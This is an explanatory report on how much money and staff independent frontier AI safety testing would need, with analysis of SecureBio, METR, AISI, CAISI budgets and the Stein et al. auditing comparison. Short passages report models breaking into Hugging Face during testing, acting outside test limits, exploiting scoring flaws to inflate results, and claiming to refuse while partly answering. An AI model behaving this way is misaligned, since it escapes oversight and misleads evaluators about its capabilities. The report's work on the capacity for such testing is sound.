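# How much money and staff independent AI safety testing would need

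## What AI safety testing is and how its capacity is measured

AI safety testing examines whether an AI system could cause serious harm, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards work. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models before release. Independent testing adds testers who neither built the model nor plan to buy it. Several published figures help estimate how many such testers would be enough and what they would cost, but the figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

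An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might put several hundred virology questions to a model and score the answers. An audit is a structured check of a developer's claims and practices. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also read internal documents and interview staff. AI assurance is the broadest term, and covers measuring and checking an AI system or its developer against stated claims or standards and reporting the result to others who rely on it. Usage varies across the field. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "assessment" for the broader judgement and "evaluation" for a particular test within it. This distinction makes counting easier, because one assessment is one complete engagement, from agreeing the scope to delivering the report, and may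 contain a dozen evaluations.

Who does the testing also matters. A developer knows its model best and has full access to it, but also wants to release it. A customer, such as a hospital buying a triage tool, tests whether the product works for the hospital's own purpose. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor a customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three jobs for third-party evaluators: confirming the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. Only the first two give the public a separate check on the developer's claims. Specialists lent to an internal team increase the amount of testing, but counting them as "outside testers" overstates how much of it is independent.

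Several incidents in 2026 made the capacity for independent testing an urgent question. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted outside a test's intended limits, so outside testing does not by itself remove the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would expand their work with third-party evaluators. On 29 September the White House unveiled a document in which executives of six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there may not be enough evaluators to fulfil them, since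 few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

### One assessment from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' biology knowledge and skills, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (SecureBio, 2026). Its account is detailed enough to show how the effort was divided among tasks.

Before testing a model, the evaluator has to decide what the work is for. France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle which decision the results will inform, for whom, and what finding would change the next step. This advice appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For SecureBio, the subject was misuse of biology. Choosing what to test then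 requires risk modelling, which means tracing how a model's capabilities could lead to actual harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Security clearance probably matters most at this stage, and private evaluators are at a disadvantage however good their scientists are.

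Evaluators also need access to the model, which the developer controls. Testing the public version of a product isn't enough, because its filters can hide what the underlying model can do. OpenAI therefore turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a "railfree" variant of a later model, which OpenAI supplied without either the filters or the trained tendency to refuse requests. Such a model is dangerous if it leaks, so the evaluator needs strong security. AISI hires people to attack its own systems in search of weaknesses, limits each working group to a named list, and gives code names to companies and test exercises. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that protecting such access also takes the developer's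 staff time, and that the staff who know how to do it may have no time to spare.

Building the tests takes a great deal of skilled labour, most of it before the model arrives. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. Somebody had to write each one and settle the correct answer, and human virologists had to take the test to provide a baseline for models' scores. For tests in which a model acts on its own over many steps, the UK government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* calls for the builder to prove that a model or a person can complete at least one sample, and to check the logs of a trial run by hand for errors. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about "zero-days", which are unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000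 each. Ten of them would cost up to $1 million, excluding salaries.

Evaluators can reuse a finished test on many models, which makes the second assessment much cheaper than the first. But a test becomes less informative once a model beats all the experts on it, as GPT-5.5 did when it outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test.

Running the tests mostly uses computing power. SecureBio put its virology questions to GPT-5.5 at least ten times each, for a total of at least 3,220 answers, which a computer can collect unsupervised. Tests of longer tasks use more computing power. In an AISI cybersecurity test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still improving at 100 million. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget will therefore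 underestimate what the model can do.

SecureBio also had three of its biologists question the model by hand for about 22 hours in total. The work took little time but required scarce expertise. All three biologists had doctorates, and they had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

Someone then has to interpret the scores, and so far this has required human readers. When METR, another nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5.4, the first result suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human review showed that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it was refusing a request and then gave part of the answer, so counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

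The report is the last step. SecureBio shows its draft to the developer, which may identify confidential business information for removal but cannot cut unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone build a weapon. AISI drafts much of each report before testing starts because there is little time afterwards.

An evaluator's budget has less effect on how much time it gets with a model than on any other input to its work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tools and catch obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5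 from 2 to 9 April. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's later Astra model, narrowed the scope of its work, and then received only four. Doubling SecureBio's staff would have let it do more in those four days but would not have given it more time.

### Four measures of capacity

Testing capacity is the amount and depth of testing that can be done in a set period with the available staff, money, computing power and access. Nobody measures it directly. Published figures use one of four proxies, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of ten.

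Headlines usually report the money pledged, which is often spread over several years and may cover offices, software or training as well as tests. For example, a company that pledges $50 million over five years provides $10 million a year. If $4 million of that goes on computing and premises, and each employee costs $300,000 a year, the remaining $6 million pays for 20 people.

Annual spending is a better measure, but it leaves out anything an evaluator receives for free. METR, for example, doesn't pay for all the computing power it consumes when using AI companies' products, so its accounts will understate the resources behind its work.

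Staffing figures avoid the problem of prices. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE. Staffing figures are an imperfect measure of testing capacity because an institute's payroll includes managers, security staff and researchers who may never run an assessment, and a full-time virologist and a full-time receptionist each count as one FTE.

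The number of assessments completed may be the most misleading of the four measures without some indication of depth, though it seems the most direct because it counts output. Suppose an evaluator has $2.9 million a year. It employs ten people at $200,000 each for 45 working weeks, which gives it 450 person-weeks and leaves $900,000 for computing and outside experts. A light assessment, which runs existing automated tests, takes three people one week and costs another $6,000. A deep one, with new tests and long expert sessions, takes five people ten weeks and costs another $100,000. The evaluator could therefore complete 150 light assessments or nine deep ones in a year.

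| Plan for the year | Light assessments | Deep assessments | Person-weeks used | Computing and outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 150 | 0 | 450 | $900,000 |
| Deep only | 0 | 9 | 450 | $900,000 |
| Mixed | 50 | 6 | 450 | $900,000 |

Every row has the same budget and staff. A light assessment costs about $19,000 and a deep one about $322,000, so the same organisation could accurately report its capacity as either 150 or 9 assessments a year.

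In practice, evaluators lean towards the mixed plan. In its early account, AISI described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days (one to two weeks with checking and reporting), a middle tier of one to two weeks with some manual work, and a top tier of several weeks, which can include studies of how much a model helps real people with a task. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. INESIA likewise recommends starting with light tests and going deeper where they show signs of a problem. The saving is large, but it depends on light tests not missing problems, since a missed problem means the deeper tests are never run. AISI called the reliability of light tests an open scientific question.

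### Everyday business AI and frontier models

Most AI assurance covers the systems that ordinary organisations use, not dangers such as bioweapons or runaway agents. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications may hire a firm to check whether the model treats applicants fairly, protects their data and complies with the law. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out design requirements for this kind of assurance and describes a trial of a prototype. Such work is useful because, as Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI told Axios, most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it, not through the frontier laboratories.

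However, this work requires different skills and access from frontier safety testing. The loan model's checker needs to know lending law and statistics, and the client grants access because it wants the certificate. A frontier evaluator may need virologists or professional hackers, a secure place to handle a model without its safeguards, and the cooperation of one of the few frontier developers. Figures for the size of an "AI assurance market" usually count the business kind of testing, so that market could double without adding anyone able to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

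### Who tests and who pays

Four kinds of organisation do third-party testing of frontier models, or have said they will: government institutes, nonprofits, specialist firms and large consultancies. The government institutes include AISI and its counterparts in the other members of NAAIMES (2026), the international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The nonprofits include METR and SecureBio, and the specialist firms, which sell testing as their main business, include EquiStamp. Large consultancies are the most recent to enter the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture under which Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

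Money for testing can come from taxpayers, donors, the company under test, or a common fund, in which several developers contribute and a separate body pays the evaluators. In auditee-pays funding, the tested company chooses and pays its own tester. A joint investment, in which a developer and a consultancy each put money into testing capacity, is not a common fund, because no separate body stands between them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin School, distinguishes four ways of getting evaluations built (by government itself, by government with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies) but does not include a common fund.

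Organisations of the same type can have different funders, and taxpayers support private evaluators as well as public institutes. SecureBio, for example, belongs to a consortium of nonprofits and firms that won a three-year European Union contract to track how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio asks for funding to cover its costs for some assessments of companies' models, accepts none for others, and discloses which is which. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond the free computing and access, and acknowledges that even those "incentivize a cordial relationship". An evaluator funded by donations still faces that pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to see a model before release.

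## An estimate of public staffing drawn from nine other industries

One way to estimate how many public employees AI testing needs is to count the people who do similar work in industries that governments regulate. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI and how much capacity public bodies need. They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of full-time auditing staff. They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations and continuing monitoring.

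Eight of the nine regimes are American. Three of these cover products: civil aircraft, medical software, and devices that use radio frequencies. Three cover cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, on the bulk power grid, and at government contractors. Two are financial, covering the annual reports of public companies and the credit ratings of securities. The ninth regime is the EU's for large online platforms, which has less of a counterpart in the United States.

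To choose the industries, the authors started with sectors that the United States, the EU and Britain classify as critical infrastructure. They kept those with an especially high rate of innovation, judged by patents filed, and picked a typical product or security system in each.

They then rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors. They had few direct measures (they couldn't obtain the average cost of an audit, for example), so they used a stand-in for each factor.

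| Factor | Stand-in used | Nuclear plant cybersecurity | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Entry in Britain's National Risk Register | High | Low or high |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of technical standards, and share still in draft | Medium | Medium or high |
| Cost of verifying claims | How invasive the test procedure is | Medium | Medium or high |
| Sensitivity of information | Government secrecy classification | High | Low or high |
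| Market concentration | Index of market shares | High | Medium or high |
| Scarcity of skills | Typical salary | Medium | Medium or high |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | High | Medium |

The authors averaged the ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43 and medical software at 2.29. Accounting and radio devices scored lowest, at 1.43. AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86 because the authors couldn't settle six of its seven ratings. Six of the nine regimes fall within that range, so the scores don't establish that AI resembles nuclear power or aviation, and that claim has to rest on other grounds.

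Some of the AI ratings are also assumptions. For market concentration, the authors assumed that six firms share the market, two with 25 per cent each and four with 12.5 per cent. The index adds the squares of these shares, which gives 1,875. Anything above 1,000 counts as high.

### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

The authors also recorded who writes the rules, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies do all three for nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and online platforms. They mostly only set standards for accounting, radio devices, credit ratings and the power grid. Stein and colleagues used this pattern to develop a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit what.

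The procedure starts with criticality, which combines the first four factors in the table. Where criticality is high, the auditor should be independent, meaning either the public body itself or a private auditor it appoints. Under the procedure, a company could select its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised, because an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

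The next step is to assess efficiency by determining who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them at reasonable cost. The answer depends mainly on the number of audits and the rarity of the skills. For instance, there are too many kinds of radio device for the US communications regulator to examine them all, so private auditors do most of the work. A private market can usually expand faster than a government office.

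The final step is to pick a suitable auditor from four types: the public body, a private auditor it appoints, a private auditor the company selects, and the company's internal auditors. The choice can differ between writing a test, running it and judging the results.

A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, calls for an independent auditor for four reasons. The possible harm to outsiders is extreme, and it is hard to estimate. Verification is costly because it needs scarce biologists. The results are sensitive because a record of what the model got right could guide an attacker, and leaked questions could end up in the training data of later models. On efficiency, there are few frontier developers, so a public body could manage the small number of tests each year if it had the biologists, and it could appoint outside experts if it didn't. The paper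 suggests a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

The procedure gives a less definite answer for a set of questions like SecureBio's virology test. The authors recommend direct public testing for evaluations that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information, and need "gray-box" or "white-box" access, meaning partial or full access to a model's internal workings. A question set meets the first two conditions, but the tester needs only the model's answers. Read literally, the recommendation leaves the virology test to private evaluators under public oversight, along with other standardised benchmarks. The criticality step alone would assign it to public or publicly appointed testers. Governments could reasonably choose either reading, so two that follow the same paper could have quite different staffing needs.

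The authors would also leave most audits of a developer's governance and security to private firms, while the public body accredits the auditors and penalises poor work. Their staffing estimate is for a public body that runs the most sensitive model tests and oversees the rest.

### How the headcount was calculated

The estimate scales other regulators' staffing to the size of the AI industry. For each regime, Stein and colleagues counted the regulator's auditing staff and divided by the industry's annual revenue in billions of dollars. They then multiplied by 25, because they put the US generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024:

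AI auditing staff = (auditing staff in the other industry ÷ that industry's revenue) × AI revenue

The paper excluded government contractors from the comparison because it had no figure for the Defense Department's own staff, and online platforms because the regime regulating them is European. The table below repeats the calculation for the other seven industries, using the paper's staff and revenue figures.

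| Regime | Auditing staff | US revenue | Recalculated staff for AI | Published staff for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 2,500 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 723 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 340 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 163 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | $9.7 billion | 21 | Under 30 |
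| Credit ratings | 30 | $160.8 billion | 5 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | $145 billion | Under 1 | Under 30 |

The authors infer "hundreds" of staff from the more critical regimes (nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices), which range from 100 to 2,000. In their version of this table, the row for AI contains only question marks. The estimate also depends on AI's criticality and market concentration staying high. If AI turned out to be more like credit ratings, the same method would give fewer than 30 staff.

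### Checking the aviation figure

Aviation is the easiest case to check. The staff numbers come from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* for 2021 to 2030.

1. The FAA's Flight Standards division had 5,140 staff and three areas of responsibility. The authors assumed an equal split and assigned 1,713 people to the area that includes inspection and certification.
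2. That area lists five activities, one of which is enforcement. Removing enforcement leaves four-fifths of the staff, or 1,370.
3. The Aircraft Certification division had 1,354 staff and six tasks. Two of the tasks count as auditing, at about 226 people each, which adds 452.
4. The total is 1,822. Dividing by $63 billion gives 28.9 staff per billion dollars, and multiplying by 25 gives 723.

The revenue figure also depends on the assumptions that the global aerospace market is worth $321 billion, that the United States accounts for 45 per cent of it, and that commercial aircraft make up 43.5 per cent of the US share.

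The arithmetic is correct, but the equal splits are guesses, and they affect the estimate a great deal. The authors set out to study the certification of aircraft as airworthy. Counting only the 452 people in Aircraft Certification would give about 180 AI auditors, while counting everyone in both divisions would give nearly 2,600. The published range of 600 to 900 is much narrower than the uncertainty about whom to count.

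The nuclear figure has more serious problems. Thirty-six staff for $0.36 billion in revenue is 100 staff per billion dollars, but the paper prints 66.67, which is why the published band is below the recalculated 2,500. The 36 is also doubtful. It combines 12 staff each for cybersecurity programme support, a fitness-for-duty programme and "force-on-force" inspections. Only the first group is plainly cybersecurity, and on its own it would give about 830 AI auditors. The revenue figure covers spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, and using the nuclear power industry's larger income instead would reduce the estimate proportionally. The method also scales this tiny market up about seventyfold to reach $25 billion, which assumes that regulators need as many staff per dollar in a large market as in a small one. Aviation and medical devices are safer guides because both industries are larger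 than $25 billion, so the method only has to scale them down.

### Counting from the work instead

Revenue is an odd basis for staffing an AI regulator. If the industry's revenue doubles while the same developers release the same number of models, the formula doubles the staff even though there is nothing more to test. The paper acknowledges this, calling the calculation a "first, simplistic estimate" and noting that demand for audits need not follow the size of the industry.

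They also made an estimate that doesn't use revenue, by asking 11 people how much work each part of an audit would take for one new model or major update. Three worked at AI developers, three in regulators' AI auditing teams, three at nonprofits and two at universities. For the next one to three years, and assuming high criticality, they estimated that expert testing of dangerous capabilities would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. The range was the same for more technical tests of what a model can and tends to do, for studies of people using it, and for studies of its wider effects on society.

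Including smaller jobs such as benchmarks, judging the evidence and project management, a model evaluation would take 47 to 430 person-months in total, or 4 to 36 people working for a year. A body that tested ten models a year would need roughly 40 to 360 people if it could keep them busy all year, not counting any audits of governance, data or cybersecurity. The real range is probably narrower, since the separate estimates are unlikely to all be at the top or all at the bottom.

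This is a better basis than revenue because a reader can change the number of models or the depth of testing and see the effect. It also allows much more time for testing than is usual now. SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5, while ten people working for a month would have about 1,600 hours. The paper's main text gives a more modest estimate than its appendix, with up to a dozen auditors for a single threat.

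The better calculations suggest that public testing would need hundreds of staff, provided that governments run the deep tests themselves. The estimate based on medical devices is about 160 people, and the one based on aviation is about 720. Testing ten models a year at the experts' rates would take up to about 360. These calculations aren't precise enough to show whether a government should hire 150 people or 900.

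### How well the comparison holds

Nine cases, seven of them with usable staffing figures, are too few for statistical analysis. Stein and colleagues say that they haven't shown a causal link or measured whether any of the regimes works. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions, so a regulator with too few inspectors would lower the estimate. Staffing also follows criticality less closely than they suggest. The power grid scored lower than medical devices on the seven factors, but its ratio implies about twice as many AI auditors.

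The authors also admit that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they selected. More cases would help with that, but they wouldn't settle which industry AI most resembles, and that choice affects the estimate most.

I expect supporters of private auditing to draw comparisons with accounting, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a later proposal for third-party audits of AI developers, calls financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies, both good and bad. But the figure of two public staff for accounting is misleading because it leaves out the US audit regulator's own staff. It counts only two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one who handles appointments to the regulator's board and one who handles its budget. A reader who took the figure at face value would conclude that a government needs almost no staff to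 supervise a private auditing market.

Two other omissions make the totals underestimate the testing AI needs. The staff counts cover collecting and judging evidence but exclude developing the audit, which takes much of the skilled labour in AI testing. They also exclude private employees. The FAA oversees outside people and organisations to which it delegates work, but the 1,822 figure excludes their hours. A country that hired 723 public AI auditors on the aviation model would still need private testers and developers' own safety staff.

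AI's pace of change is harder to allow for. An aircraft regulator can build up methods over decades, but an AI evaluator may find last year's test useless. The authors recommend that a public body keep some spare capacity, maintain a pool of accredited outside experts, and sign framework agreements in advance so that it can bring them in quickly. They also expect the need for public staff to change over time. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, regulators learned from direct access, wrote more standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors take over some of the work. The same could happen in AI, but only if the tests stay useful long enough to become standard.

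Because there are few large developers, few audits are needed, which makes direct public testing practical. A surge of new developers would require more staff and, past some point, more private auditors. The revenue formula doesn't account for the number of developers, so it would give the same estimate for six as for sixty.

### What has changed since 2024

The $25 billion revenue figure is the most outdated input, and the authors noted at the time that the industry was growing. At aviation's ratio, each additional $10 billion of AI revenue adds about 290 staff, so an industry with $100 billion in revenue would need about 2,900. I don't think anyone should read this as a real requirement. It mostly shows how quickly the formula stops being useful in a fast-growing industry.

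The experts' estimates date from the first half of 2024, and the authors warned that practice was changing fast. Reusable tests should have made some of the work cheaper since then, but stronger models need harder tests, so the net effect on staffing is unclear.

Aviation staffing has changed much less. The FAA's *FY25 Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* gives about 7,700 people in the whole aviation safety organisation in September 2024, and its *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* gives 7,477 on 10 January 2026. If the auditing staff shrank by the same 3 per cent, the estimate for AI would fall by only about 20 people.

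The FAA's recent hiring record is more relevant to an AI regulator than that small decline. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424, and hired 60 engineers and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026). It now plans to hire 351 inspectors and 90 engineers in fiscal 2026. In the staffing estimate, about 86 per cent of the FAA's auditing staff are technical specialists, which would mean about 620 of the 723 AI auditors. Those AI specialists would also cost more than the FAA's. The salary websites used for the estimate put an aircraft engineer at $113,000 to $128,000 a year and a deep-learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000.

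## What government testing institutes would cost: the US centre and its UK counterpart

The United States and Britain already run public institutes that test frontier models, and their spending helps check the 2024 estimate that public testing needs hundreds of staff. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI.

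CAISI tests models before and after release and researches how to make AI systems secure. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The May agreements raised the number of developers that have agreements with CAISI from two to five, in a year when its appropriation didn't grow.

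Testing is only part of CAISI's work. In March 2026, its chief of staff presented slides listing five focus areas, including encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). Counting CAISI's whole budget as testing capacity would therefore overstate how much testing it funds.

### CAISI's budget and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and allowed up to $10 million of that to go to CAISI, according to the congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

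The higher figure comes from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), which adds $5 million, one year's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. Since May 2025 the fund's managers have favoured full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The loan shouldn't count as permanent income, so about $10 million is the better estimate of the funding CAISI can rely on.

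CAISI's headcount is harder to determine. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions and 82 full-time equivalents for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, on a budget of $56 million, and CAISI is only a fraction of that. IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs is equivalent to about $457,000 a person, including overheads, contracts and computing. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 33 people.

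### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the "AI readiness" tasks in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. Readiness means the government's ability to anticipate, prepare for and respond to new AI capabilities. The plan recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them.

To price the tasks, IFP sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff each group would need, based on conversations with members of evaluation organisations and staffing at similar institutes. It assumed everyone would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied that salary by 1.8 to cover running costs, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, which gave a total of about $350,000 a person.

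Dividing each group's cost by that rate gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people. The other rows in the table are calculated backwards from the $84 million total using IFP's percentages: 10 per cent on top of staff costs for other overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing.

| Item | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
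| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | About $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads | About $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | About $7.1 million | – |
| Computing | About $5.7 million | – |
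| Total | $84 million | About 184 |

The row for leadership and support doesn't quite match IFP's description. IFP says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 people and a total of $74 million to $79 million. Either the full model has more support staff or it includes a cost that the summary leaves out. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The estimate amounts to an institute of roughly 165 to 185 people, at most 109 of whom would build or run tests, since the group of 70 also writes standards.

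IFP also priced a "limited" CAISI at $26 million. That would pay for about 57 people, assuming the same total cost per person as in the full version. The limited version would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments.

NIST asked for $16.05 million to add 34 AI positions in 2027, or about $472,000 each, which supports IFP's figure of $457,000 per person. The number of people is much less certain because it rests on IFP's judgement of how large each team should be. IFP says its budget is on a par with those of peer organisations, but it checked its staffing against such organisations, including Britain's institute, so the similarity is weak evidence that either institute is the right size.

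IFP also signed *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026) asked Congress to raise spending on NIST and CAISI. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but an advocate for more funding has little reason to look for ways to do the job with fewer people.

Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too low. IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too low for senior technical staff and too high for administrators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Paying an extra $100,000 to each of the 109 people who build and run tests would add about $11 million before overheads.

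The allowance for computing is a share of staff costs, so it doesn't depend on how many models CAISI tests or how thoroughly it tests them. If one attempt at a long cybersecurity task used 100 million tokens at $10 per million, it would cost $1,000. Trying 100 such tasks ten times each would cost $1 million per model. At that rate, the whole computing budget would cover fewer than six models, with nothing left for biology. Free access from developers would reduce the bill, but CAISI would then depend on developers for that access.

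IFP's most doubtful assumption is that finished evaluations will last for many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who build them for other work. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had already outscored every human expert on SecureBio's virology test. If tests become outdated that quickly, CAISI would permanently need most of the 70 people in the largest group.

### What the estimate leaves out

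IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The $84 million does not cover their share, so total government spending would be higher than CAISI's budget.

The estimate also includes few staff for general capability tests, on the grounds that companies already do them well. This saves money but means less independent checking of companies' results, and IFP says it would still be useful for CAISI to run and review such tests. IFP also deliberately kept staffing low for research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, since people outside government can do much of that work, but it thinks those teams could usefully be much larger.

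Duties beyond the Action Plan would cost extra. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so its figure and IFP's cover different duties.

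### Ways to close the gap

The simplest solution is for Congress to appropriate more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, apparently because it leaves out an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million. Either amount would pay for the limited CAISI but fall about $56 million short of the full version.

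A separate bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, less than the administration requested. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources instead blamed a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million. Both explanations could be true, and in both accounts committee members wanted to spend more than the bill allows.

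None of this had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The article also describes a stopgap law that holds military construction funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. If the stopgap treats the Commerce Department the same way, CAISI began the fiscal year with about $10 million and five developers to cover. The Senate committee's bill for Commerce was still a draft on 12 November.

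The Commerce Department could increase CAISI's funding without Congress by moving money from other parts of NIST. IFP points to the account that funds NIST's laboratories, since the agency's leaders can reallocate most of that money. But the administration has already asked Congress to cut laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. Taking another $56 million for CAISI would use nearly 8 per cent of the reduced budget, leaving less for fields such as quantum science and biotechnology, which also face cuts.

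The department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It would be better suited to building a secure computing facility or developing tests over a short period than to paying permanent salaries. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff, but IFP doubts that these measures would support even the limited version.

IFP's remaining proposal is a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. Congress would create it through a bill called the EPIC Act. The foundation would pay for fellowships, partnerships with industry and other projects suited to flexible private funding, while appropriations would still cover CAISI's core work.

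### Whether industry money would compromise the tester

Funding through the foundation would be safer than having developers pay for their own audits, because a developer wouldn't choose its tester or pay for a particular assessment. Philanthropists could also give, so CAISI wouldn't have to rely on the companies it tests. A fellowship scheme could help with recruitment, which Kratsios described as CAISI's main difficulty. He wants experts to come into government for "tours of duty".

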